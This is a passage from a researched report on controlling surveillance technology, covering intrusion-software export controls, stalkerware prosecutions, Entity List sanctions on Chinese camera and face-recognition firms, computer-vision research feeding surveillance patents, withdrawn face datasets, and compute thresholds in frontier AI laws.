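A company needs a licence to export the software that builds spyware, the tool that delivers it and the console on which police read the target's messages. The program hidden on the target's phone is called intrusion software, and the target can carry the phone across a border without an export licence. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they wanted to curb commercial spyware such as FinFisher. They did not mean to control the exploits that researchers exchange, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

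### Why defenders use the same techniques

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. In a 2016 speech on *Intrusion Software and the Wassenaar Arrangement*, US congressman Jim Langevin described this as one of the most effective ways to secure a network. A good tester gets past the defences and copies a file without setting off alarms, as a real thief would. The tester's toolkit may therefore generate and deliver intrusion software, even though the network's owner has asked for the attack.

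Researchers who find a flaw in a phone have to explain to its manufacturer how someone could exploit it, often with working code as proof. If the manufacturer is in another country, that explanation can count as an export of technology for developing intrusion software.

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) argues that the definition of intrusion software confuses a technique with one of its uses. Its examples include Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts other programs and changes how they run, which developers use to find bugs and repair security flaws, and BlackICE, an early personal firewall that installed itself by modifying how Windows ran.

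These examples are weaker than they look, because it is not obvious that the makers designed either product to escape detection or defeat protections, as the first condition requires. Both products do meet the second condition. Access Now, a digital-rights group, reviewed sales brochures and technical documents and concluded that the controls applied to a narrow subset of systems. The objection to controlling technology is stronger, because a full account of how to break into a phone is the same whether the recipient wants to repair the phone or spy on its owner.

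Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which is software designed to send out data without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. Spyware is of little use unless it can send data to whoever is watching. This definition would exempt a penetration test that the network's owner had approved. But a licensing officer can't always tell from the code whether anyone will give permission. For example, an employer could install the same monitoring program on staff phones openly or in secret.

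### The American draft of May 2015

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) set out how the US Commerce Department's export agency would apply the new controls. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions other than for exports for the US government. The agency said the rule would cover some penetration-testing products and proprietary research on vulnerabilities.

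It would normally refuse a licence for products that contained or supported rootkits or "zero-day" exploits. A rootkit hides deep inside a computer's operating system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker hasn't yet fixed. Penetration testers may need both tools to imitate a skilled attacker.

The agency tried to soften the effect by promising favourable treatment for American companies' subsidiaries in most countries, and it expected to grant broad licences to some customers. But the draft went further than the international agreement required. According to Hinck, it removed an existing exemption for commercially available software and offered no exception for security research. Under US law, sharing an exploit with a foreign national could also require a licence, even inside the country. A security firm in Texas might have needed permission before showing the code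 to an Indian engineer in the same office.

Kevin Wolf, the official in charge, later told Congress that the department had received "more than 260 comments, virtually all of them negative" (Wiggin and Dana, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). Security companies such as Symantec opposed the draft, as did human rights and internet freedom groups. In December 2015, 126 members of the House of Representatives, more than a quarter of the chamber, asked the White House to reconsider, according to The Washington Times (2015).

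The software industry group BSA supported keeping spyware from repressive governments, but said the draft would have "no impact on the spread of surveillance technologies" (*The Langevin-McCaul Letter Is a Triumph for Congressional Oversight on Cybersecurity*). That was a prediction from a group whose members sell software. There was better evidence that the draft would obstruct defensive work, because the agency itself had said the draft covered penetration-testing products.

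At a hearing in January 2016, the State Department's Ann Ganzer said that with hindsight "clearly we would have negotiated differently", according to Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016). The House Oversight Committee noted that the Commerce Department withdrew its draft. By the end of February, the government had decided to renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software. That December, the other members of the Arrangement refused to narrow them. EU countries had controlled intrusion software since 2015, so they had less reason than the United States to reopen the text.

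### The exemptions of 2017 and the American rule of 2021

The Wassenaar states agreed to three changes in December 2017. The term "command and control", which describes an operator's console more precisely, replaced the broad wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software. The states also exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyberattack, and software limited to basic updates. A researcher could now send a manufacturer the details of a flaw without a licence, but the changes did not explicitly exempt penetration-testing tools.

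The United States introduced its own rule in October 2021 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). The rule requires a licence for these products, with a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The table shows how the exception would apply to an American company exporting a penetration-testing kit.

| Customer | Licence needed? | Reason |
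|---|---|---|
| A bank in Brazil that wants to test its own network | No | The exception covers most countries and customers |
| A government ministry in Saudi Arabia | Yes | The exception excludes most government customers in countries of concern |
| A private software company in China | Usually | China is under tighter controls, though some customers and defensive work are exempt |
| Anyone the exporter knows will attack a network without its owner's permission | Yes | The exception excludes this use in every country |

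The last row resembles the permission test that Bratus and colleagues had proposed seven years earlier. An exporter also loses the exception if it has reason to know about the planned attack, so it can't ignore obvious warnings.

Only 12 people and organisations commented on the new rule, according to the Federal Register (2022). One company warned that the rule would discourage cross-border cooperation, because firms would have to check whether foreign researchers were acting for a government before talking to them. The agency kept the requirement, arguing that governments could otherwise obtain the tools through intermediaries.

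The likely burden was much smaller than in 2015. In product categories that existed before the rule, American companies made 980 shipments in 2020, and the agency expected about one in eight to need a licence. A commenter called the agency's estimate of $2,520 a year in compliance costs far too low, but nobody offered another figure. The rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar states agreed on the original controls.

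### Did spyware sales fall?

Nobody has a reliable figure for total sales of surveillance technology. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, found that a widely quoted estimate of $12 billion has no rigorous source. Export licence records provide some evidence. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) collects the EU's published figures, which break down licence refusals by product for 2017.

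| Product | Licences granted in 2017 | Refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone interception equipment | 168 | 20 | 11% |
| Network surveillance systems | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| Systems for intrusion software | 16 | 13 | 45% |

If the two counts cover the same applications, EU governments refused almost half of the applications for intrusion software that year. The controls blocked some exports, but the figures don't show whether the customers bought spyware elsewhere, and some of the licences may have been for penetration-testing tools. From 2015 to 2022, the yearly number of licences or applications for intrusion software ranged from 7 to 25, with no clear trend.

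Companies can also respond to export controls by moving. FinFisher reportedly shifted its spyware work to offices in countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it remained subject to German law. Munich prosecutors were investigating the company when it became insolvent in 2022, and in 2023 they charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Other companies stayed and complied, and one European producer of network surveillance systems told researchers that export controls had advantages, such as more political and economic support from its own government.

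Relocation is probably a smaller problem than governments that grant licences too readily. Of the 43 spyware makers that Bromley and Maletta counted, 25 were in India, Israel and Italy. India and Italy belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and Israel applies its dual-use list without being a member. But the Arrangement's guidelines, which recommend that governments consider human rights when they license weapons, make no such recommendation for dual-use goods. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed the export of Predator spyware to Madagascar.

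Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a general licence to export widely, but revoked it in 2016 after a hacker published the company's emails. The emails showed sales to countries such as Sudan and Ethiopia. A licensing office can learn a lot about a company's customers, but the public learned more about Hacking Team's customers from the leak than from Italy's licensing process.

The controls also have technical gaps. Spyware needs no licence to move between most EU countries, and a customer can sometimes use it through a cloud service without the software crossing a border. At least 15 companies in the EU make tools for extracting data from seized phones and computers, yet EU governments reported only two licences or applications for such tools in 2021 and 2022. The companies may be selling products that fall just short of the technical definition. In 2021 the EU introduced a "catch-all"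 rule for unlisted surveillance products that might be used for repression, but by September 2025 Bromley and Maletta had found no reports of its use.

Face recognition is not on the Wassenaar list. The European Commission once proposed controlling exports of biometric tools, but industry and some member states resisted. In July 2024, the United States proposed requiring a licence to export face recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and scanning crowds. Adding such systems to the Wassenaar list would need the consent of all members, including Russia and Ukraine, and agreement has become harder since Russia's invasion in 2022. The EU has started to act without such agreement, and in September 2025 it added products to its own dual-use list that the international export control groups had not added to theirs.

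### Did research suffer?

The Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls have harmed security research in some cases, but there is no good measure of the harm. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo that paid researchers to break into phones and passed the flaws to the manufacturers. The organiser blamed the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the controls. The same year, a British student left some exploits out of a published dissertation, partly because of the Wassenaar rules.

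The contest returned to Tokyo in 2016 with a new sponsor, before the exemptions existed, which suggests that the controls made research legally riskier and more expensive but not impossible. A large company could pay lawyers to work out what it might send abroad, but a student might find it easier to publish less.

American researchers avoided most of these problems because the US government delayed its rule until the exemptions were in place. The delay also meant that American exporters faced no specific control on intrusion software until 2022, although older encryption rules already covered many of the same products.

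### The American ban on wiretapping devices

Since 1968, 18 U.S.C. 2512 has made it a crime in the US to make, sell or possess a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The law also bans advertising such devices, or advertising an ordinary device as a way to eavesdrop. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Phone companies, American government agencies and the agencies' contractors are exempt in the normal course of their work.

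Congress meant the ban to cover a small group of products. A Senate report gave examples such as a transmitter hidden in a martini olive and a microphone disguised as a cuff link. It said that a device isn't exempt merely because it has some innocent uses. A baby monitor can also pick up private conversations, but its design is mainly useful to parents.

The test is sometimes harder to apply. In the early 1990s prosecutors used the law against people who sold modified satellite television decoders, and appeals courts at first disagreed about whether it covered the decoders.

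Today the law's most obvious targets are makers of stalkerware, apps that someone secretly installs on another person's phone to read their messages and track their movements. The Coalition Against Stalkerware points out that makers often present these apps as tools for parents to monitor their children. Much of the code could be the same for either purpose, so prosecutors need evidence about the app's design, such as whether it hides itself, and about its marketing.

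Bryan Fleming, who ran the stalkerware company pcTattletale from Michigan, provided evidence against himself by advertising to people who wanted to spy on their partners. An undercover agent posing as a customer and a marketing partner approached him. Fleming pleaded guilty in January 2026. In April a judge sentenced him to supervised release and a $5,000 fine, according to CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release*.

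The conviction of pcTattletale's operator was the first of a stalkerware maker in the United States since 2014, when the maker of StealthGenie was fined $500,000 and received no prison sentence. The Record's *Stalkerware operator pleads guilty in rare prosecution* reports that investigators began looking at pcTattletale and more than 100 other stalkerware websites in June 2021. pcTattletale had already closed in 2024 after a data breach. With so few convictions and such a small fine, the ban on selling stalkerware is unlikely to deter many sellers.

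New York's attorney general used other laws to obtain $410,000 from another stalkerware developer, who also had to notify the people under surveillance. Notification allows victims who didn't know about the app to remove it or seek help, which a fine alone doesn't do.

The ban seems to have done little harm to legitimate research, probably because it covers so few products. It also does little about AI surveillance. It doesn't cover a program that recognises faces in silent video, because the program intercepts no communications, and it exempts government agencies and their contractors, who buy most surveillance technology.

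### The Entity List and Chinese surveillance companies

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, citing mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the face recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the voice recognition company iFlytek.

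Anyone supplying a listed organisation with American goods, software or technology needs a licence, and for most products the department's default was to refuse one. The rule also covers some foreign goods with American components. It doesn't cover published research or software that anyone can download, so the face recognition companies could keep using both.

Hikvision prepared for the restrictions by stockpiling parts, and its inventories roughly doubled during 2019. Its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan that year to more than 92 billion in 2024. The company might have grown faster without the listing, but it survived the loss of American suppliers. Most of its revenue came from China, where the US government couldn't block sales of its cameras.

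The face recognition companies did worse. Megvii tried and failed to go public in Hong Kong and then in Shanghai. Yitu also abandoned a planned listing. SenseTime did go public in Hong Kong in December 2021, but its revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan that year to 3.4 billion in 2023, and it turned to generative AI. The Entity List can't account for all of this, because the US Treasury had separately banned Americans from investing in several of these companies, and Chinese local governments had less money to spend on cameras.

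Some companies found ways around the restrictions. SenseTime told investors in 2021 that the listing applied only to its Beijing subsidiary. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek was renting access to advanced Nvidia chips that it could not buy.

There is no good evidence that the 2019 listings reduced surveillance in Xinjiang, where the police already had the cameras and could buy more from Chinese suppliers. In March 2023 the United States also listed five Hikvision subsidiaries that worked there, and in late 2024 Hikvision said it had ended its part in five contracts in the region. American pressure may have contributed to that decision, but ending a contract does not by itself shut down the surveillance system already installed.

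The US Entity List has hurt some spyware companies more than it hurt Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker. The United States listed NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, in November 2021. Israel then reportedly cut the number of countries its companies could sell cyber tools to from 102 to 37. Bromley and Maletta write that observers widely credit the American measures with significantly affecting the companies they targeted. NSO depended on foreign governments, foreign lenders and Israel's permission to export, whereas Hikvision had a large market at home. In May 2025 the US government declined a request to remove NSO from the list.

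### Sorting products by code, purpose or customer

The three controls use different evidence to separate harmful sales from legitimate ones. The Wassenaar controls depend on the product's technical functions, the wiretapping ban depends on what the product's design makes it mainly useful for, and the Entity List depends on who the customer is. The table shows how they apply to four sales by an American company.

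| Sale | Wassenaar control, as the US applies it | Wiretapping-device ban | Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penetration-testing kit to a bank in Brazil | No licence needed | Probably legal | No effect |
| An app for secretly reading a partner's messages, to a man in Ohio | No effect, because the sale is domestic | Crime | No effect |
| Ordinary computer chips to Hikvision | No effect | No effect | Licence needed, with refusal likely |
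| Face-matching software to a foreign police force that isn't listed | No effect, because the list omits face recognition | No effect, because faces are not communications | No effect |

A technical description lets an exporter check a product before selling it, provided the description is accurate. Intrusion software was hard to describe accurately because attackers and defenders need many of the same functions. Listing customers instead avoids that problem, and a government can do it quickly. But officials usually have to learn of a customer's abuses first, and they may be reluctant to list a friendly country's police.

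The purpose test suits a product with one main use, such as stalkerware. It works badly for face recognition, because a company can advertise its software solely as a way to find missing children while also selling it to police who use it to identify protesters.

The American version of the Wassenaar control became workable after officials added conditions about the customer and the network owner's permission. Those conditions resemble a law on use, although they apply at export. They also let companies develop the tools freely at home, which the 2015 draft would have made difficult for any company with foreign engineers. This supports Perault's view that rules should follow what people do with a technology. It does not support waiting until someone has used the technology, because the exporter's government has little power over how a foreign police force uses software it already has.

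The Commerce Department extended its export powers to AI models in June 2026. A licence requirement can stop a company from shipping a finished face recognition product, but it still can't stop a foreign developer from building one with published methods.

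## Computer-vision research and its path into surveillance

Those published methods come mainly from computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images and video. Its researchers worked out how to find a face in a photograph, follow someone from one camera to the next and label what a person is doing. If surveillance systems depend on this research, restricting it might prevent harms that laws on use would not. This depends on how much of the research ends up in surveillance and whether anyone has succeeded in restricting it.

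### From conference papers to patents

*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) traced papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's leading conference, to the patents that cite them. The finished study, which Nature published in 2025, covers more than 19,000 conference papers from 1990 to 2020 and more than 23,000 patents.

Six researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 patents citing them. They recorded what kind of data each technology extracts, using the most specific category that fitted. The preprint gives this breakdown:

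| Data extracted | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified | 9% | 13% |
| Only non-human data | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows add up to 90% of papers and 86% of patents. The journal's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* (2025), gives the same figures for the published version. The preprint's summary figure for papers and patents together was 90%, but its own counts give 88%.

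To cover the whole collection, the team then searched the patents for words the readers had associated with surveillance and counted any patent containing one as a surveillance patent. Surveillance patents cited half of all papers cited by patents in the 1990s and 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold.

Most of that rise came from growth in the total number of papers that patents cite, which increased 3.5-fold in the preprint's data, from 664 to 2,327. The share of these papers linked to surveillance grew 1.6-fold, which is a real change but a much smaller one than "fivefold" suggests.

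The published Nature paper also replaced the preprint's term "surveillance patents" with "surveillance-enabling patents", as quoted in The Week's *5-fold surge in research linked to surveillance-enabling patents study finds* (2025). The new term is more accurate because the study shows what the technology makes possible, not what anyone did with it.

### What the study can show

The team drew its hand-read sample only from papers cited by at least one patent, so the 90% figure doesn't describe computer vision as a whole. Scimex's headline that most of the research "is for spying on people" goes well beyond the evidence.

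The categories are also very broad. One paper in the sample that counted as extracting data about a human space described how to divide a scene into objects and illustrated the method with a photograph of an office. A car that brakes for a pedestrian has to extract data about a human body, but few people would call that surveillance.

Luca Soldaini, who co-wrote the study, defended the broad definition in 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. He said that a self-driving car records pedestrians who never agreed to it, and that police have asked for such footage as evidence. This is a good reason to limit how long carmakers keep video and who may demand it, but a weaker reason to restrict research on detecting pedestrians.

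The word search can count patents it shouldn't and miss patents it should count. The preprint lists 57 words and phrases, including "surveillance", "prison" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "man", "office" and "recommend". A patent for a surgical robot that mentions the surgeon's hand would count. The team checked each word in ten randomly chosen patents and dropped unreliable ones, such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. With a sample this small, a word that misleads in one patent out of ten has a 35% chance of showing no errors.

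The search is also more likely to link heavily cited papers to surveillance, because one matching patent is enough. The preprint counted more than 11,000 surveillance patents, roughly half of the collection. At that rate, a paper cited by five unrelated patents has a 97% chance of being linked to surveillance. But the readers found that 86% of the patents they read extracted data about people, so by the team's own definition the word search probably missed many surveillance patents.

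Even a patent that concerns surveillance doesn't show that anyone deployed the technology. Companies patent many inventions they never build, and a patent may cite a paper only as background. The study doesn't trace any paper to a surveillance camera in use.

One patent in the study explicitly lists automated patrols of the US borders with Canada and Mexico among its uses. The team also looked for technologies that guaranteed people control over their data, and found none in the 200 documents.

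The readers noticed that authors often wrote "objects" when they meant people as well. One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but tiny print in a figure lists "person sitting" among its classes. Kalluri and colleagues call this obfuscation. Much of it may be habit, since "object detection" is the usual name for finding anything in a picture. Either way, a funder or ethics board that skims abstracts for research on people will miss some of it.

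### Why another count found 5.5%

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reached a far lower figure in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*. They estimated that 5.5% of about 260,000 English-language computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 14,000 papers, dealt with the visual surveillance of people.

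They used a language model to identify each paper's task from its title and abstract, and counted six tasks: recognising faces, actions and emotions, recognising the same person on different cameras, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool face recognition. The table shows why the two studies disagree.

| | Nature study | CSET count |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A paper cited by a patent that contains a listed word | A paper that addresses one of six tasks |
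| Share of what | Conference papers that patents cite | All English-language computer-vision papers |
| Result | 79% in the 2010s | 5.5% in 2015–2019 |
| A method for sharpening blurred pictures | Counts if, for example, a citing patent mentions a face | Doesn't count |
| A method for recognising the same car twice | Counts if, for example, a citing patent mentions licence plates | Doesn't count |

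Both figures can be right. CSET left out picture sharpening because it improves wedding photos as well as surveillance footage, and left out cars because it was studying the surveillance of people. Acharya and colleagues call their count conservative. But even the six tasks they included have innocent uses. One of them is detecting attempts to fool face recognition, which a bank does when it checks whether a customer is holding up a photograph instead of showing their face.

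CSET's figure is a better guide to how much research a narrow ban would stop, and the Nature study's figure is a better guide to how much it would miss. A ban on the six tasks would affect about one paper in 18. It would not cover general methods such as object detection, which appeared in roughly half of the papers from 2019 and which surveillance also uses. In 69% of the subfields that the preprint examined, most of the papers with patents were linked to surveillance patents, and the subfields included computer graphics. If the Nature study is right about how widely surveillance draws on computer vision, banning research in a small part of the field would not cut off the supply of methods for surveillance.

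A national ban would also leave much of the world's research uncovered. Researchers at Chinese institutions produced 36% of the world's visual surveillance papers in 2015 and 42% in 2019. Over the same period, the annual number of papers on recognising the same person across cameras quadrupled to almost 600, and 56% of the five-year total came from China. China's share was large mostly because it publishes so much computer-vision research of every kind. Surveillance tasks made up 6% of its output in the field, compared with 4% in the United States and the EU and 7–8% in India, Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

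### The face datasets that stayed in use

Universities and companies have also tried to restrict research at an earlier stage, by withdrawing the images used to train models. In 2016, Microsoft released MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of about 10 million images of about 100,000 people, taken from the web. Despite the dataset's name, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that it included not only celebrities but also people who merely need an online presence for their work. *Microsoft Celeb*, a page by the investigators who exposed the dataset, reports that they included more than 750 journalists. Another dataset, DukeMTMC, consisted of video of people walking across Duke University's campus.

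By June 2019, after an investigation by the artist Adam Harvey and reporting by the Financial Times, their creators had taken both datasets offline. Microsoft told the newspaper it had removed the site "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research-ethics rules. Stanford removed a third dataset, made from a livestream of customers in a San Francisco café. According to BusinessDay, companies that had used Microsoft's images included IBM, Nvidia and Alibaba, as well as SenseTime and Megvii, which the United States later put on its Entity List.

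Peng, Mathur and Narayanan then checked what the withdrawals had achieved in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or datasets and models derived from them. In a 20% sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. Multiplying by five suggests more than 600 uses in the year after the withdrawals. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they had found at least 135 papers using the Duke data, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences.

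The data survived because other people had copied it. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original Duke videos, but two derived datasets still contained images from them. Microsoft's original dataset was still available through file-sharing sites, and they found 21 online repositories offering models trained on it. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but just three of the 21 repositories kept that condition. A company could therefore use a model trained on the faces without downloading the dataset itself.

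Microsoft's explanation that a challenge was over probably made matters worse, because it gave researchers no reason to think they should stop using the pictures. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) records that a group at Imperial College London offered a cleaned-up version as training data for a conference workshop in the same year. Peng and colleagues recommended that creators remain responsible for a dataset after its release, and that conferences and users share that responsibility.

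Researchers have continued to use withdrawn datasets. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) found that DukeMTMC was still one of the two most widely used datasets in the studies it covered, and mentioned that Duke had retracted it. *FunFace* (2026), which presents a way to recognise faces in poor-quality pictures, reports results from training on data derived from MS-Celeb-1M to allow comparison with earlier work. Its ethics statement notes the dataset's withdrawal and includes a promise not to pass the data on.

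Some of the continued use protects people. Researchers used MS-Celeb-1M to build datasets for measuring racial bias. *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses data derived from it to test tools that hide people's identities in pictures. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) uses another dataset derived from it to show that developers can overstate how accurate their software is. About 89% of the people in that dataset also appeared to be in WebFace42M, a large training collection, so a model trained on WebFace42M would be tested largely on people already in its training data. A complete withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M would also have prevented this check.

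### What journals, conferences and ethics boards forbid

Retracting a paper doesn't erase its method, since other laboratories have usually had years to read it. In 2019, critics asked the publisher Wiley to retract a 2018 study that had trained software to distinguish Uyghur faces from Tibetan and Korean ones. Wiley at first declined, saying the article concerned a technology and not its application. The journal later retracted it after Curtin University in Australia, where one of the researchers worked, raised concerns about research ethics. Publishers have also retracted genetic studies of Uyghurs over doubts about consent.

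These decisions usually rested on consent, which protects the people who supply the data. Even if every student in the Wiley study had freely agreed to be photographed, that would have done little for the people most at risk, who were Uyghurs the police might later scan.

Under the Common Rule, the federal regulation that ethics boards at American universities follow, the boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among the risks of a study. The rule also exempts much research on public information, which can include photographs from the web.

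Suppose a team wants to film 200 students and train a program to recognise people by the way they walk. The ethics review board will ask whether the students agreed, how the team will store the video and whether it could embarrass anyone. The board is not supposed to ask whether police will use the program on a masked crowd. If the team downloads public videos of strangers instead, it may not need a full review.

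Conferences ask somewhat broader questions. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tells authors in its code of ethics not to use withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them. The code also says nobody should use surveillance to predict protected characteristics such as ethnicity. A conference can reject a paper that breaks these rules, but it can't stop the authors from posting the work online. Many conferences mainly ask for a statement about possible harm. *FunFace* includes a careful statement, but it still used faces from a withdrawn dataset for training.

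Funders have more power because they decide before the work begins. The European Commission asks applicants for research money whether their work could be misused, and its guidance mentions surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties. But a government that wants surveillance technology is unlikely to refuse money for it on ethical grounds. The EU spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project to detect lies from the faces of travellers at its borders. In the United States, the intelligence research agency IARPA has paid teams to recognise people from long distances and from drones.

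The law leaves most of this to the institutions. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and export controls mostly spare published work.

### The case for stopping some research

In 2019, the scholar Luke Stark compared facial recognition to plutonium, arguing that its dangers far outweigh its few good uses. On this view, rules about who may use it come too late, because its existence makes abuse likely. The MS-Celeb-1M dataset supports part of this argument, since Microsoft couldn't recall its 10 million images once others had copied them. Published methods are even easier to copy. The ease of copying also limits what a ban could do now, because anyone with a laptop can download a face recognition model. Plutonium is easier for governments to control because it is rare and hard to make.

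Others see refusal as a matter of conscience. Joseph Redmon, who created the popular object-detection program YOLO, said in February 2020 that he had stopped computer-vision research because of its military uses and its effect on privacy. In a statement by Trinity College Dublin, where she works, Birhane suggested that colleagues "collectively protest and cancel surveillance projects" and turn to the ethics of the field. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes how hard refusal can be for early-career researchers. When its authors told senior colleagues that they feared complicity in violence, they felt the advice they received treated the tools as inevitable. Some colleagues also warned them against becoming "merely" the "ethics person" in their area.

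One researcher's refusal may change little. Other developers released a fourth version of YOLO two months after Redmon announced that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. A researcher may still reasonably not want to contribute to harm that will happen anyway. But refusal can slow surveillance only if many researchers take part, and those who remain can use everything the others have published.

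Collective refusal has worked best against narrow targets. In June 2020, more than 2,000 researchers and others signed a letter against a forthcoming paper that claimed to predict from a face whether someone was a criminal, and asked all publishers to reject such work. Springer Nature replied that it had already turned the paper down. The objection was easy to accept because the claim was both scientifically weak and dangerous. Software that sorts people by ethnic group for the police is a similar case. It may work, but it is hard to name a legitimate purpose that needs it, and the same is true of the secret wiretapping devices that American law forbids.

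### Shared methods and useful audits

Most research has no such single purpose. *The Use of Closed-Circuit Television and Video in Suicide Prevention* describes programs that find people in video, follow them and interpret their behaviour to spot someone in danger. Police would use the same steps to follow a demonstrator. Cars need to detect pedestrians, and apps for blind people describe who and what is in front of a phone. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* notes that face recognition has helped to identify fallen soldiers and document war crimes. A ban on research into finding and recognising people in pictures would hold back all of these uses.

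The overlap between computer-vision research and surveillance is growing. Stanley, an analyst at the ACLU, explains that older video surveillance software could detect only the few things its makers had laboriously trained it to recognize. Newer systems use vision-language models, which are related to the models behind chatbots and accept both pictures and ordinary sentences. A guard could type "man with a red backpack" even if no one had done research on recognizing backpacks or on surveillance. Restricting research on the six tasks in CSET's count would barely affect such a system.

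Research has also exposed flaws in surveillance technology. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. The following year, NIST found that many face recognition algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. These results gave campaigners some of their best evidence. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon paused sales of its system to the police.

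A ban on face recognition research that made no exception for audits would have prevented that work. Audits also lead companies to fix their products. After the 2018 study, the companies it named reduced their software's errors on darker-skinned women. However, more accurate software is also more useful for surveillance.

A middle course is to do the research but release only part of the result. *ReGraph* (2026) models how the brain recognises actions and acknowledges that the method could be used to monitor workers. The release consists of research code and a model trained on only 33 kinds of hand movement. This makes misuse less convenient, though a competent engineer could presumably use the same code to train a model on more movements. The restriction has few drawbacks, and other scientists can still check the work.

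Another option is to require consent for training data. In November 2025, Sony AI announced a dataset for testing bias that its *Being 'Seen' vs. 'Mis-Seen'* describes as "consent-driven". A consent requirement would have protected the journalists in Microsoft's collection. But developers may soon need few real faces, and the requirement would then restrict very little. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) reports that models trained on recent sets of artificial faces match or beat models trained on CASIA-WebFace, an older collection of half a million real photographs.

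## Rules on the most powerful AI models

Legislatures have mostly not restricted computer-vision research. The restrictions on development that they have debated since 2024 apply to frontier models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Most of these rules impose legal duties on developers that train a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), known as a compute threshold. Inspectors can estimate how many operations a company used from the chips it used and how long it ran them, but this count is a much poorer measure of how useful a model is for surveillance.

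### From SB 1047 to the measures of June 2026

The table compares three laws or bills with compute thresholds.

| Rule | Models covered | Main duties | Harms it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cost of over $100 million | Write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, hire auditors | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million |
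| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish safety information, report critical incidents | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce risks, prevent theft, report serious incidents | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society |

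Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill that Howard had opposed and Bengio had supported. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, and that the bill didn't take into account whether a system handled sensitive data. Both objections fit face recognition well, though he wasn't writing about it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold but mostly requires transparency.

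The EU's code of practice for frontier developers names four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also asks developers to consider fundamental rights, including privacy, which provides some basis for addressing surveillance. The California laws provide almost no basis for doing so.

The US government acted less formally. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis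 in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check whether officials consider surveillance.

### The computation behind a face recognition model

ArcFace, a face recognition method that Jiankang Deng and colleagues published in 2019, shows how far such models fall below the thresholds. Deng's team trained its main model on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, the dataset Microsoft withdrew. This version had about 5.8 million pictures of 85,000 people. The computation needed for training follows from two numbers:

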